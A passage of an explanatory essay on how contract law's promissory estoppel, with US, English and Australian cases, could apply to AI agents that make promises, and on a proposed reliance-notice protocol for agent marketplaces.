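Penalties also work only if somebody can collect them. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing agents' incentives through payments may not be feasible. If B has only a 50% chance of collecting its $500, S expects to pay $250 and will leave on Friday for anything above $750. Doubling the penalty to $1,000 would restore the right threshold, unless S's company has no money to pay it. A deposit is more reliable, but it ties up S's cash, and a supplier with thousands of open promises may not be able to afford one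 for each.

Finally, the contract may not cover what happens. S might deliver half the machines, or deliver them six hours late, when the only penalty is for not delivering at all. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) raises this problem and also argues that a penalty needs a legal basis, because otherwise an agent that owes one can invoke legal doctrines to avoid paying. The paper's proposed system therefore uses contract law to work out a fair amount when the agreed terms don't cover the case.

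## What does the law protect when someone has relied on a promise?

Once B accepts S's offer, the two companies normally have a contract, and B can claim damages for non-delivery whether or not it relied on S. Reliance matters more when there is no contract, for example because B acted on S's offer before accepting it, or because S promised something and asked for nothing in return. American, English and Australian courts treat these cases differently.

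Common-law courts have traditionally enforced a promise only if the promisee gave or promised something in exchange, called consideration. Open Casebook reprints *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s that shows how harsh this rule could be. A man wrote to his brother's widow, who lived about sixty miles away, that if she came to see him he would let her have a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved. Two years later he put her in an uncomfortable house in the woods, and then made her leave that too. A jury awarded her $200, but most of the judges thought he had only promised a gift, so she got nothing.

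### Promissory estoppel in the US

American courts later developed promissory estoppel to deal with such cases. Under section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise can bind the promisor without consideration if the promisor should have expected somebody to act on it, somebody did, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". Suppose B is still trying to win its client when it asks S for a price:

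| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| A promise | S tells B on Monday that it will hold Friday's machines at $500 while B bids for the job |
| Reliance that S should expect | S knows that B will use the $500 price in its bid |
| Actual reliance | B wins the client at $900 and spends $150 on preparation |
| Injustice unless the court enforces the promise | S withdraws on Friday, when B can no longer buy machines elsewhere |
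| A remedy, which the court may limit | B recovers its $250 loss, or the full $500 that performance was worth to it |

It can be unclear what was promised. In *Harvey v. Dow*, a woman built a house for about $200,000 on land that her parents had talked for years about passing on to their children. The trial judge found the promises too vague to enforce because nobody had agreed which piece of land she would get. In 2008 Maine's highest court sent the case back, noting that the judge had considered what the parents said but not what they did. Her father had agreed to the site and done much of the building work. Similarly, S promises B very little by saying "we usually have room on Fridays," but this might amount to more if S then asks for B's data and starts loading it.

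A court deciding whether there would be injustice can consider how reasonable and substantial the reliance was, and how formal the promise was. The same factors affect the remedy. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a distributor mistakenly tells a man that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and will send him at least thirty radios. The man spends $1,150 getting ready and receives no radios. He can recover the $1,150 but not the profit he would have made on the radios. In the next illustration, the distributor misleads him deliberately and with the manufacturer's approval, and the manufacturer owes him the lost profit as well. On this approach, B would be more likely to get $500 instead of $250 if S had never meant to hold the machines.

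### Using an offer before accepting it

American judges have disagreed about whether estoppel should stop a supplier from withdrawing an ordinary commercial offer. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that it should not in *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros., Inc.* (1933). Gimbel, a merchant, offered to supply the linoleum for a public building but had underestimated the amount by about half. It discovered the mistake and telegraphed a withdrawal, which reached the contractor, Baird, a few hours after Baird had used the price in its own bid. Baird could not withdraw that bid without great loss. It won the job, formally accepted Gimbel's offer, and sued when Gimbel refused to deliver.

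Judge Learned Hand thought that Baird had not accepted the offer merely by using the price. If Baird had won and then backed out of the building contract, Gimbel could not have sued Baird, so it would be odd to bind only Gimbel. Hand accepted that estoppel could protect people who rely on promises of gifts, but Gimbel had offered an exchange and asked for acceptance. Baird could also have protected itself by insisting on a contract before it used the price.

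The Supreme Court of California took the opposite view in *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958). Drennan was bidding to build a school, and on the last day his office took between 50 and 75 subcontractors' bids by telephone. Star Paving's bid of $7,131.60 was the lowest for the paving, so he used it in his own bid of $317,385 and won the contract. He went to Star's office the next morning, but before he could accept, an engineer told him that the price was a mistake and that Star now wanted at least $15,000. After several months Drennan found another firm to do the work for $10,948.60, and Star had to pay him the difference, $3,817.

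Justice Traynor found that Star's bid included an implied promise not to withdraw it before Drennan had a chance to accept. Star had wanted Drennan to use its price because a low overall bid improved Star's chance of getting work. Hand had worried that only one side would be bound. Traynor's partial answer was that a contractor who has won the job can't delay accepting in the hope of a better price, or reopen the bargaining and still hold the subcontractor to its original bid.

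Drennan would also have lost if he had had reason to suspect a mistake. But the highest and lowest paving bids in that area usually differed by 160%, so a low price didn't look suspicious. If Star had said that it could revoke its bid at any time before acceptance, the court would have allowed it to.

Drennan received expectation damages, since the award gave him the price he had been promised. If S withdrew on Tuesday, B would also want expectation damages, because reliance damages would be zero.

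Hand's advice to get a contract first seems easier for B to follow than it was for Drennan, whose office was taking dozens of calls. B can send S an acceptance that takes effect only if B wins the client, and get an answer in seconds. If B doesn't, its reliance looks less reasonable. But S can just as easily label its offer "revocable until accepted", and if it doesn't, Traynor's argument still applies.

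### Offers that must stay open

Some statutes settle in advance whether an offeror can withdraw. One is the "firm offer" rule in section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted. If a merchant signs a written offer to buy or sell goods and promises in it to keep the offer open, the merchant can't withdraw it during the stated time, or for a reasonable time if none is stated. That period can't exceed three months. The rule applies even if the other side hasn't paid for the promise or relied on it. S's computing time is probably a service and not goods, so the rule wouldn't cover it, but a marketplace could adopt the same rule for its members.

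The UN sales convention, which governs many sales of goods between businesses in different countries, has the opposite default. Under Article 16, a seller may revoke its offer as long as the revocation reaches the buyer before the buyer sends an acceptance. S's cancellation on Monday morning would therefore have come too late, because it arrived at 10:06 and B had sent its acceptance at 10:05.

Article 16 has two exceptions. A seller can't revoke an offer that indicates, by a fixed time for acceptance or otherwise, that it is irrevocable. It also can't revoke an offer if the buyer reasonably relied on it as being irrevocable and acted on it. The second exception resembles Drennan's case, except that the buyer must have had reason to think that the offer would stay open, and not just that the price was real. Under the first, an agent that sets a deadline merely to limit its exposure could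 accidentally make its offer irrevocable. "Open until noon" might mean only that the offer expires at noon, or also that S won't withdraw it before then, so S should state which it means.

### Why English judges call estoppel a shield

English courts have used promissory estoppel mainly to stop people from enforcing rights they have promised not to enforce. In *Central London Property Trust Limited v. High Trees House Limited* (1946), the tenant company leased a block of London flats for £2,500 a year and sublet them. Many of the flats stood empty during the war, so in 1940 the owner agreed to halve the rent. By early 1945 the flats were full. The owner later claimed the full rent for the last two quarters of that year, and won.

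The judge, Alfred Denning, thought the promise had bound the owner even though the tenant gave nothing for it. But both sides had understood it to apply only while the flats were partly empty, so it ended when they filled up. Denning didn't have to decide whether the owner must also give notice. He added that the courts had refused to let a promisor act inconsistently with such a promise, but had not awarded damages for breaking it.

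In *Tool Metal Manufacturing Company Ltd v Tungsten Electric Company Ltd* (1955), the House of Lords considered the notice needed to end a suspension of payments. A manufacturer used another company's patents under a licence. It owed a royalty, plus "compensation" when its sales passed a monthly limit, but the patent owner had suspended the compensation during the war. In March 1946 the owner claimed compensation again in a counterclaim, and it later sought payment from January 1947 onward. The manufacturer objected that the counterclaim didn't mention the suspension or give a date for its end.

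Viscount Simonds thought the counterclaim made clear to the manufacturer that it could expect no more indulgence. Nine months had given it ample time to adjust. An earlier railway case had required the notice to give a date, but Simonds didn't think fairness always demanded one. He also warned that "mere acts of indulgence" in business don't create rights unless they lead the other side to change its position. So a supplier that overlooks one late payment hasn't promised to overlook the next.

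The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, said in *Ajayi v. Briscoe* (1964) that a promisor can go back on its promise after reasonable notice. The promise becomes final only if the promisee can no longer return to its earlier position. Suppose S and B have a contract that lets S cancel any booking free of charge until Friday morning. On Monday S says it won't use that right this week, and B takes on its client. S can reclaim the right on Tuesday, while B can still buy elsewhere, but not on Thursday, when it is too late for B to do so.

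If S cancels on Friday anyway, B can sue for the missing machines, and estoppel prevents S from relying on the cancellation clause, but B's claim still comes from the contract. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a husband promised his wife £100 a year and never paid. She had promised nothing in return, and he hadn't asked her to give up her right to apply for maintenance. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim, and one judge adopted the husband's lawyer's phrase that estoppel is a shield and not a sword. LawTeacher's *Combe v Combe*, a student summary updated in March 2026, still treats the case as the leading authority. So if S promised B free machines as a favour, B would have no claim in England when they failed to arrive. Land is an exception, as English courts have granted new rights over land to people who relied on an owner's encouragement.

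### When silence misleads

Australian law lets a promisee go further, and the leading case is about a party that stayed silent. In the High Court of Australia's *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd v Maher* (1988), Waltons, a retail chain, was negotiating to lease a shop that Mr and Mrs Maher would build on their land. Waltons needed the building by early February 1984. On 7 November 1983 its solicitor sent an amended agreement and said he would let the Mahers' solicitor know the next day if Waltons objected to any of the changes. He sent no objection, and the Mahers signed the agreement, returned it and began demolishing the old building.

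Meanwhile, Waltons was having doubts about its retail strategy and told its solicitor to "go slow". It knew by 10 December that the demolition was under way. The Mahers heard nothing until late January, when they learned by letter that Waltons would not proceed. By then Mr Maher had poured two-fifths of the concrete slab and laid most of the brickwork.

Waltons had never signed, so there was no contract. Chief Justice Mason and Justice Wilson agreed that merely relying on a promise doesn't make it binding. But Waltons had encouraged the Mahers to think that its signature was a formality. Once it knew they were spending money, and with time short, it had to either complete the contract or warn them that it hadn't decided. The court upheld the award of damages.

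The ruling limits what B can achieve by sending S a reliance notice. If S has only said that it is thinking about the job, B can't put S under an obligation by announcing that it has started spending. Justice Brennan explained in the same High Court of Australia case that a party to negotiations is ordinarily free to withdraw as long as both sides recognise this. In an earlier dispute over land in Hong Kong, the government lost even though it had spent a substantial sum under an agreement marked "subject to contract". But if S has led B to think that the deal is settled, a reliance notice makes S's silence much harder to excuse.

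Brennan also questioned the English limit, because he saw no logical reason why a promise not to use a right against B could protect B but a promise to give B a new right could not. He thought estoppel was meant to prevent the loss that reliance would cause, so a court should enforce the promise only as far as needed to prevent that loss. B would therefore get reliance damages.

Australian law has not fully settled whether a claimant can sue on estoppel alone. Silink's *Can Promissory Estoppel be an Independent Source of Rights* quotes judges who were still unsure. But the High Court has continued to protect reliance. Stacks Law Firm's *Promissory estoppel one day all this will be yours which case won* describes a 2024 ruling for a man who stayed in uncertain, badly paid work because of what he was told he would receive.

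### When software makes the promise

In all these cases, people made the promises or at least wrote the letters. If S is a language model and nobody at its company read the message to B, the company might argue that it hadn't promised anything.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. He flew to Toronto and back, then applied. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications after travel. The tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website.

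The UN commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as legislation. The two sides can agree on how to attribute a system's actions, for instance through a marketplace's rules. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A party can't escape responsibility just because the result was surprising.

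Deciding what S's company knew is harder. Waltons lost largely because its staff had seen the demolition. If B sends a reliance notice and only S reads it, no human at the company knows that B is spending money. It seems right to treat the company as knowing anyway, because it chose S to receive its messages. Otherwise it could avoid any duty to warn B by never looking at the logs. The problem matters less under Section 90, which also covers reliance that the promisor should have expected.

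In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. Because of a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. The program always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority asked what its programmer knew or believed from when he wrote it until the trades. He had set an extreme price for times when the program lacked market data, but the majority found that he had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest, reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

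The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model because no programmer decides in advance what S will offer B. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on state of mind, under which judges might have looked at a system's design and the circumstances in which somebody put it into operation. They left the rule out, and judges will have to work out an answer case by case.

### Relying on a machine's mistake

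The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a company's website is less accurate than another. It awarded him C$650.88, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and fees. He would have saved the same amount if the chatbot had been right. The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information) rather than promissory estoppel. The ruling may also help B less than it helped a grieving customer, because B can read a linked page in an instant and a court might expect it to.

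Suppose S mistakenly offers the machines for $5 instead of $500. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets a person undo a mistake made while using somebody else's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. This would protect an employee at B's company who typed the wrong quantity into S's order form, but not S's company, because no person made S's mistake. S's company might still be able to undo the deal if the two sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and B had skipped it. Otherwise it would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

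UNCITRAL offers an optional rule for such cases. B may not rely on S's message if S's company could not reasonably have expected it, and B knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. A $5 offer for machines that usually cost $750 should make B suspicious, while a $500 offer would not. But the company may struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected the $5 offer if everybody knows that language models sometimes make absurd offers. It could then be bound by an offer that B knew was a mistake, unless the ordinary law of mistake released it.

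### Does the law need new rules for agents?

UNCITRAL's guide assumes that existing law can deal with unexpected outputs. Some of those who prepared the Model Law thought a separate rule unnecessary and possibly harmful because it might interfere with established national law and trade customs, so the rule is optional. Courts have adapted before. *Baird* and *Drennan* arose from telegrams and telephone bids, and the judges decided both cases without a special law for telegrams or telephones.

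Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) think companies need something more definite, and need it before legislators are likely to provide it. Their working draft for the European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, was prepared with UNCITRAL and contains terms that two companies can put in a long-term contract or a marketplace can impose on its users. Under these terms, neither side may challenge a deal solely because no human reviewed it. The companies can also list which agents they may use. If one uses an unlisted agent, that company can be in breach, or it can remain bound by what the agent does and have to cover the other side's losses.

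The draft also lets the companies choose what counts as an "unexpected outcome", a phrase for which the law has no common definition. Suppose the contract permits sales of up to $10,000 and lets each company set its own minimum price. S's company sets $450, and S sells to B for $400:

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Is the $400 sale unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the limits in the contract | No, since the contract allows any sale up to $10,000 |
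| Is one the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably not, since suppliers often give discounts |
| Departs from the settings the user chose under the contract | Yes, although B could not see the $450 minimum |

B should prefer either of the first two definitions. Under the third, if the contract also lets S's company disown unexpected outcomes, B could lose the machines because of an instruction it could not check.

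Existing law is already fairly clear about who is bound, and the proposed terms would mostly confirm it. They would add more on mistakes, where companies can benefit from agreeing in advance what counts as one. But such terms protect only companies that have agreed to them. A buyer that relies on a stranger's promise will still depend on estoppel, and on which country's courts hear the case.

Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing. Moffatt bought his tickets in November 2022 and got his decision in February 2024, from a tribunal meant to be quick and cheap. B would be unlikely to spend fifteen months recovering $250. Agents that make thousands of small deals may more urgently need a marketplace that keeps the messages, holds the deposits and can decide such claims within days.

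## Can estoppel be built into an agent protocol?

Estoppel can be built into an agent protocol to a limited extent. A marketplace could let suppliers withdraw their promises freely at first, then charge them for withdrawing once a buyer has acted on a promise and told the supplier so. Two computer scientists worked out the basic rules in 2006. Checking what the buyer has lost and collecting the money are much harder.

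### A promise that hardens when somebody relies on it

Letia and Groza, in *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments* (2006), took the usual notation for commitments and added rules from contract law. They pay most attention to the gratuitous promise, for which the promisor asks nothing in return. Their main rules for it are, in plain words:

| What happens | Effect |
|---|---|
| The promisor makes the promise | It is an open offer, and nobody owes anything yet |
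| The promisor cancels the open offer | The offer ends without penalty |
| The offer expires before anybody relies on it | It lapses |
| The promisee relies on it and notifies the promisor | The promisor now has an obligation |
| The promisee releases the promisor | The obligation ends |
| The promisor fails to perform in time | It owes reliance damages, which normally replace the original obligation |

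A promisee accepts a gratuitous promise by relying on it, which means acting on it and reporting that it has, whereas in an ordinary deal it accepts by making a promise of its own. A seller that makes a gratuitous promise takes a considerable risk, because the buyer can bind it without owing anything in return. Letia and Groza rank five ways of arranging delivery and payment by the seller's risk, and this one is the riskiest. S and B's usual deal, in which S owes the machines if B commits to paying, is in the middle.

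The law protects reliance that the promisor should have foreseen. A program can't easily work out what another program should have foreseen, so Letia and Groza count a fact as foreseeable if somebody has notified the promisor of it. In their example, a buyer tells its supplier that it has relied on the supplier's promise by committing to deliver an item to a named client within three days.

This test is easy to apply, but it differs from the law in two ways. A promisee that sends no notice gets nothing, however obvious its reliance, whereas Star Paving knew without a message from Drennan that contractors use the bids they receive. A notice could also make foolish reliance count as foreseeable, which would let B run up losses at S's expense.

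"Defeasible" in the title refers to logic in which a conclusion can hold until a stronger rule overturns it. Some of the rules, called defeaters, can only block a conclusion. Suppose S offers the machines to whoever pays $500 in advance, and B pays $200 and tells S. S could normally cancel until B had paid in full. Under Letia and Groza's rules, the part payment activates a defeater, which blocks the conclusion that S's cancellation ended the offer. Another rule is needed to establish that S owes B the machines.

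Letia and Groza chose defeaters because English judges call estoppel a shield and not a sword. But their model also awards damages for breaking a gratuitous promise, which English courts generally refuse to do. The model is closer to American law, although *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In* (Stone and Stremitzer, 2020) reports that American judges seem usually to award expectation damages in estoppel cases, not the reliance damages that Letia and Groza use.

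### Calculating the loss

*Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* describes a simulated supply chain into which Groza later built these ideas. If an agent fails to deliver on time, the market calculates the damages that agent owes. The designer can choose expectation damages, reliance damages, an agreed penalty or "opportunity cost" damages, which leave the victim as well off as its best alternative contract would have. If S withdraws on Friday, opportunity cost damages give B $250, the same as reliance damages, because B's best alternative was to pay $750 elsewhere and break even.

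The damages formulas need care. In one example, a producer buys three inputs for 5, 9 and 12 and sells its product for 34, for a profit of 8. If the supplier of the most expensive input backs out, expectation damages are 8 and reliance damages are 3. The reliance figure adds the 1 the producer saved in total on the other two inputs, compared with its bids, to the 2 it received for the product above its own valuation. This is a strange way to measure reliance, because the result depends on how good those deals were rather than on how much money the producer stands to lose.

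The paper's rule on notice is more useful. A promisee's loss can be much larger than the contract price, for instance if B loses $5,000 because it lacks $500 worth of machine time. The market awards the full loss if the promisee warned the promisor of the risk, and otherwise no more than the contract price. A promisee that forgets to send a notice therefore keeps some protection, which seems fairer than the all-or-nothing rule of 2006. The paper announces experiments with agents that rely a lot or a little and that share or hide information, but it reports no results.

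### A minimal protocol

The protocol below illustrates how these parts could fit together. It is not an existing standard. Suppose S promises on Monday to hold Friday's machines for B at $500. B can't order them yet, because S takes orders only from buyers that have uploaded the data for the job, and B's client won't send its data until Thursday. The other suppliers, which charge $750, have no such rule. If B could order from S immediately, it would have a contract and wouldn't need a reliance notice.

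| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Revocability field | S marks its promise "revocable until B relies". It could also have chosen "revocable at any time" or "irrevocable until Thursday evening" |
| Reliance notice | B writes that it is about to take on work that depends on the machines, and could lose $250 |
| Reply | S has ten minutes to accept the figure, set a lower cap or refuse. If it doesn't reply, a cap of $300 applies, which S published with its promise |
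| Notice period | S can withdraw free of charge until the end of Wednesday |
| Remedy | If S withdraws later, it pays B's loss, within the limits that the notice and the cap set |

So for a late withdrawal,

payment = the smallest of B's actual loss, the amount in B's notice and S's cap

B should spend nothing until S has replied or the ten minutes are up. S's right to reply stops B from making S liable for whatever B chooses to spend. The published cap stops S from escaping liability by keeping quiet, as Waltons tried to do with the Mahers. If S refuses, B learns before spending anything that it has no protection.

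Now suppose a rival offers S $900 at 9:00 on Tuesday, before B has sent a notice or signed its client. S withdraws, pays nothing, and earns $400 more than it would have from B. B misses a $250 profit but is no worse off than if S had never promised.

In the second run, B sends its notice at 10:00 on Tuesday and S accepts it a minute later. B signs the client and spends $150. The rival's $900 offer arrives on Thursday morning, an hour before B can place its order, and S withdraws. B can no longer buy machines elsewhere, so it loses the $150 and owes its client $100. S pays B $250, which brings B back to zero. S is still $150 better off for switching.

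But S and B together are $100 worse off once B's lost profit is counted. This is the usual weakness of reliance damages. Under expectation damages, S would have turned the rival down, but B would have had to prove its expected profit as well as the money it lost, and S would have needed a higher cap.

B's notice doesn't restrict S until Thursday, because B can still break even by buying elsewhere before then. Letia and Groza similarly note in a footnote that the sooner the promisor cancels, the lower the reliance damages.

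B's notice may cross with S's withdrawal, just as an acceptance can cross with a cancellation. Under the simplest rule, the withdrawal takes effect if S sent it before receiving the notice. B can accept this rule because it hasn't spent anything yet. But if the network loses the withdrawal, B will wrongly conclude after ten minutes that it is protected, so S should keep resending the withdrawal until B acknowledges it. Ordinary code should record each step, since the models that Wei and colleagues tested often failed to track whether a promise still stood.

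### Would agents abuse it?

B could send a reliance notice seconds after every promise, just to make it expensive for S to withdraw. People do something similar even when no rule protects them. Stone and Stremitzer had students exchange promises to send each other money, then drew lots to decide who would be the promisor. Keeping the promise cost the promisor $3. Before the promisor decided whether to keep it, the promisee could invest up to $6. Investing $1 earned a small profit if the promisor kept the promise, and anything more was wasted.

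Without enforcement, 22.7% of promisees invested more than $1. Stone and Stremitzer think these promisees were trying to make the promisor feel too guilty to let them down. This may have worked a little, as promisors were willing to send the money in 39% of cases after an investment of $1 and in 49% after one of $6. Other students played under a version of promissory estoppel, in which a promisor who broke a promise owed expectation damages if the promisee had invested at least $1. Under this rule, only 8.3% of promisees invested more than $1, and 93.2% of promisors kept their promises, compared with 47.5% without it.

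So protecting reliance doesn't necessarily lead to excessive reliance, and may even reduce it. But 96% of promisees who had received a promise invested enough to trigger the protection, while only 48% invested anything without that protection. If a notice is free, B will presumably always send one. This does limited harm under the illustrative protocol, because B can recover only its actual losses and S can withdraw without charge until Wednesday night.

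The experiment is only a rough guide to that protocol. It used expectation damages, and Stone and Stremitzer cite earlier experiments by Sloof and coauthors in which reliance damages led to more over-investment than expectation damages did. Guilt also probably matters little between AI agents, judging by how coolly the agents in Yao and colleagues' games exploited suppliers that had already invested.

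B may also lie about its losses. In Letia and Groza's model, an agent that reports a fact commits to its truth, so a false notice is a breach. This helps only if somebody discovers the lie, but nobody has to check a notice unless S withdraws late and B asks for money. Suppose the marketplace audits one claim in ten and B exaggerates its loss by $100. B gets away with it nine times out of ten, so it gains $90 on average before any fine. The fine must be above $900 to make the lie unprofitable.

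An exaggerated notice can do damage even without a payment. If S believes that B will lose far more than $250, it may turn down a rival's offer that would have left S and B better off in total. S should therefore make its own estimate before it reads B's figure.

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) recommends this order for important judgments between agents and reports a test of it on Claude Opus 5, using questions the model couldn't answer from memory. When the model could only search the web, it adopted another agent's false answer 54.2% of the time if it saw that answer first, and 31.6% of the time if it had already recorded its own. When it could also open pages and run code, it adopted a false answer it saw first 4.2% of the time. The prompts differed in more than their order, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between 54.2% and 31.6% was due to order. Still, a way to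 check B's claim, such as the signed client contract, would probably help S more than reading messages in the right order.

Liu points out that an agent can make a false claim with little effort and force the other side into a laborious investigation. Liu suggests deposits, stakes and random audits as remedies, but leaves their design open.

### Would suppliers stop announcing their plans?

If any announcement could make S liable, S might say less, and B would have less information to plan with. The revocability field is meant to prevent this by letting S mark an announcement "revocable at any time" and speak freely.

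Every supplier might then choose that mark. But a supplier that rarely withdraws late gives up little by offering protection, and may win cautious buyers by doing so. Suppose S makes $200 by delivering, withdraws only because of faults that it discovers on Thursday, and pays B $250 each time. If S needs to offer protection to win B's business, it is worth offering only if

200p > 250(1 − p)

where p is the chance that S delivers. This means p must be above about 0.56. B needs only 0.5 to rely on S without protection, so even if B knows nothing about S's record, it can take the offer of protection as a good sign.

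But promises without a reliance notice may become less dependable. In Stone and Stremitzer's experiment, promisors said what they would do for each amount the promisee might invest. If the promisee had invested nothing, 46.9% of those who had made a promise would have kept it without the estoppel rule, but only 24.7% with it, though neither group faced a penalty in that case. Perhaps promisors subject to the rule thought that a promisee who didn't bother to trigger it had released them from their promise. If agents behave the same way, B shouldn't count on S's goodwill once the marketplace gives B a formal way to protect itself.

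### How much does B have to reveal?

The sample notice in Letia and Groza's paper names the buyer's client and gives the delivery date. S might use that information to approach the client directly. In the illustrative protocol, B has to give only an amount, which it can round up to hide the exact figure. S still learns roughly how badly B needs the machines, and may charge more next time.

B can keep its evidence private until there is a dispute. Its notice includes a hash, a short code calculated from the text of the client contract. S can't recover the contract from the hash. If S later disputes the claim, B shows the contract to an arbitrator, who recalculates the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since Tuesday. Liu proposes hashes for a similar purpose, to keep personal data out of permanent records. Letia and Groza propose a commitment like a non-disclosure agreement, in which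 one agent reveals a fact only if the other promises to keep it secret.

### What about "reasonable" reliance?

Courts ask whether the promisee's reliance was reasonable, and no set of rules can anticipate everything that affects the answer. Suppose S warns B on Wednesday morning that its cooling system is unreliable but doesn't withdraw. B could buy other machines for $750 but decides to wait, and S withdraws on Thursday. It isn't obvious who should bear the $250 loss.

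Groza's market deals with a simpler version of this problem. Under its rules, victims should take reasonable steps to limit their losses, and a victim who finds a substitute receives only the difference between the two prices. The paper gives the formula for a buyer that breaks a contract. If the same rule applied to S, S would owe $250 even if it withdrew on Tuesday and B broke even with replacement machines. Under the usual definition of reliance damages, S would owe nothing.

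The illustrative protocol avoids most of these questions by using figures and deadlines that S has seen and could have refused. Defeasible rules make it easy to add an exception, for instance that a promisee can't recover losses it could have avoided after a warning, but somebody has to think of the exception first. Liu would send the remaining disputes to the people behind the two agents, with a report that shows the agents' records side by side. A marketplace arbitrator would probably be more practical for a claim of $250.

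### Who makes S pay?

Liu's framework is designed to have no authority above the parties, so an agent's owner who refuses to pay risks mainly a bad reputation. That risk may be enough to deter companies that trade every week, but it won't deter a supplier that plans to disappear.

The published cap makes a deposit easier to arrange. S knows on Monday that it can't owe B more than $300 unless it agrees to more, so it can leave that amount with the marketplace. A supplier doing a favour may not bother to leave a deposit, and B should then treat the promise as unprotected.

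Even without a deposit, a good record helps future buyers. Liu proposes that both sides sign any change to a commitment, and that unanswered requests stay on record as such. The record would also list changes made with notice separately from breaches. Other buyers could then see whether S tends to withdraw on Tuesday or on Thursday.

### Fixed periods and fixed penalties

Two simpler rules don't require anyone to prove reliance. S could make its promise irrevocable until Thursday evening, or it could agree to pay $250 whenever it withdraws, as in a leveled commitment contract. Here is what S would pay under each rule:

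| Rule | Tuesday, B has done nothing | Thursday, B loses $250 | Thursday, B loses $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable until Thursday evening | S can't withdraw | S can't withdraw | S can't withdraw |
| Fixed penalty of $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Reliance notice with a $300 cap | $0 | $250 | $300 |

An irrevocable period works best for short offers, such as a price that stays open for an hour while the buyer compares suppliers. The buyer needs only a clock to tell whether the offer still stands, and the supplier is unlikely to receive a much better one in that time. Over several days the rule becomes expensive. On Tuesday morning, S would have to turn down an extra $400 to keep the offer open for a buyer that had done nothing and might never place an order. The rule also needs a remedy for faults, since S can't deliver machines that have broken down.

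A fixed penalty suits routine deals in which most buyers would lose about the same amount, or in which losses are hard to verify. B doesn't have to reveal anything about its business, and S knows exactly what leaving will cost. Groza suggests that penalties calculated after a breach could also be efficient because they reflect market conditions, but says that this needs testing.

Reliance notices make most sense for early plans and free promises that reach many agents, few of which will act on them. Suppose S promises to provide twenty buyers with machines next month, and two of them rely on the promise and would lose $250 each if it were broken. A fire then destroys the machines too late for anyone to replace them. A fixed penalty of $250 per buyer would cost S $5,000, while reliance claims would cost it $500. The risk of paying the fixed penalty might well have deterred S from sharing its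 plans.

### What developers have built so far

Recent software for agent commitments contains some of the necessary parts. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for programming agents that reason about what they owe. In its example of an online sale, the seller's offer creates two commitments. The seller must ship within five time units of payment, and if it doesn't, it must refund the money within another two.

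A reliance remedy could have the same structure. In the standard notation, S's promise to hold the machines would come with a second commitment:

C(S, B, B's notice is in force and S withdraws after Wednesday, S pays B's loss up to the cap)

Azorus would need additions to support estoppel. It can detect when a commitment begins, when its condition comes true, when it expires and when the promisor fulfils or violates it, but it has no event for cancellation, release or reliance. Developers would also want to check any new messages carefully, because the agents in the example sale can send and receive just six kinds of message in 658 different ways.

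Chopra and colleagues evaluate Azorus with arguments and examples rather than experiments. Azorus runs agents written in the programming language Jason, not language models. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) lists it as alpha software, an early version.

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) does use language models. Its agents answer questions about industrial maintenance by sending each other precise commands to search a shared database, and each kind of message creates a commitment. For example, an agent that receives a request must return the result or an error. The system answered 90% of 500 test questions correctly, compared with 67% when the agents communicated in ordinary English.

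This suggests that language-model agents can work with messages that have fixed meanings. But the agents in Ben Khaled and Monticolo's tests all worked for the same organisation, and none of their seven message types withdraws a commitment. The agents could also verify a claim by repeating the search, but S can't check B's losses that way.

Liu has a working system for the agents of a single person, but hasn't tested the part of the framework that would connect different people's agents. None of these projects tests estoppel, and there seems to be no published experiment testing it with language-model agents. Stone and Stremitzer's game would be easy to adapt for such an experiment. Researchers could have models play it with and without the estoppel rule, and vary the remedy and the cost of claiming reliance. They could also let promisees overstate their losses, which the students in the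 original game couldn't do.
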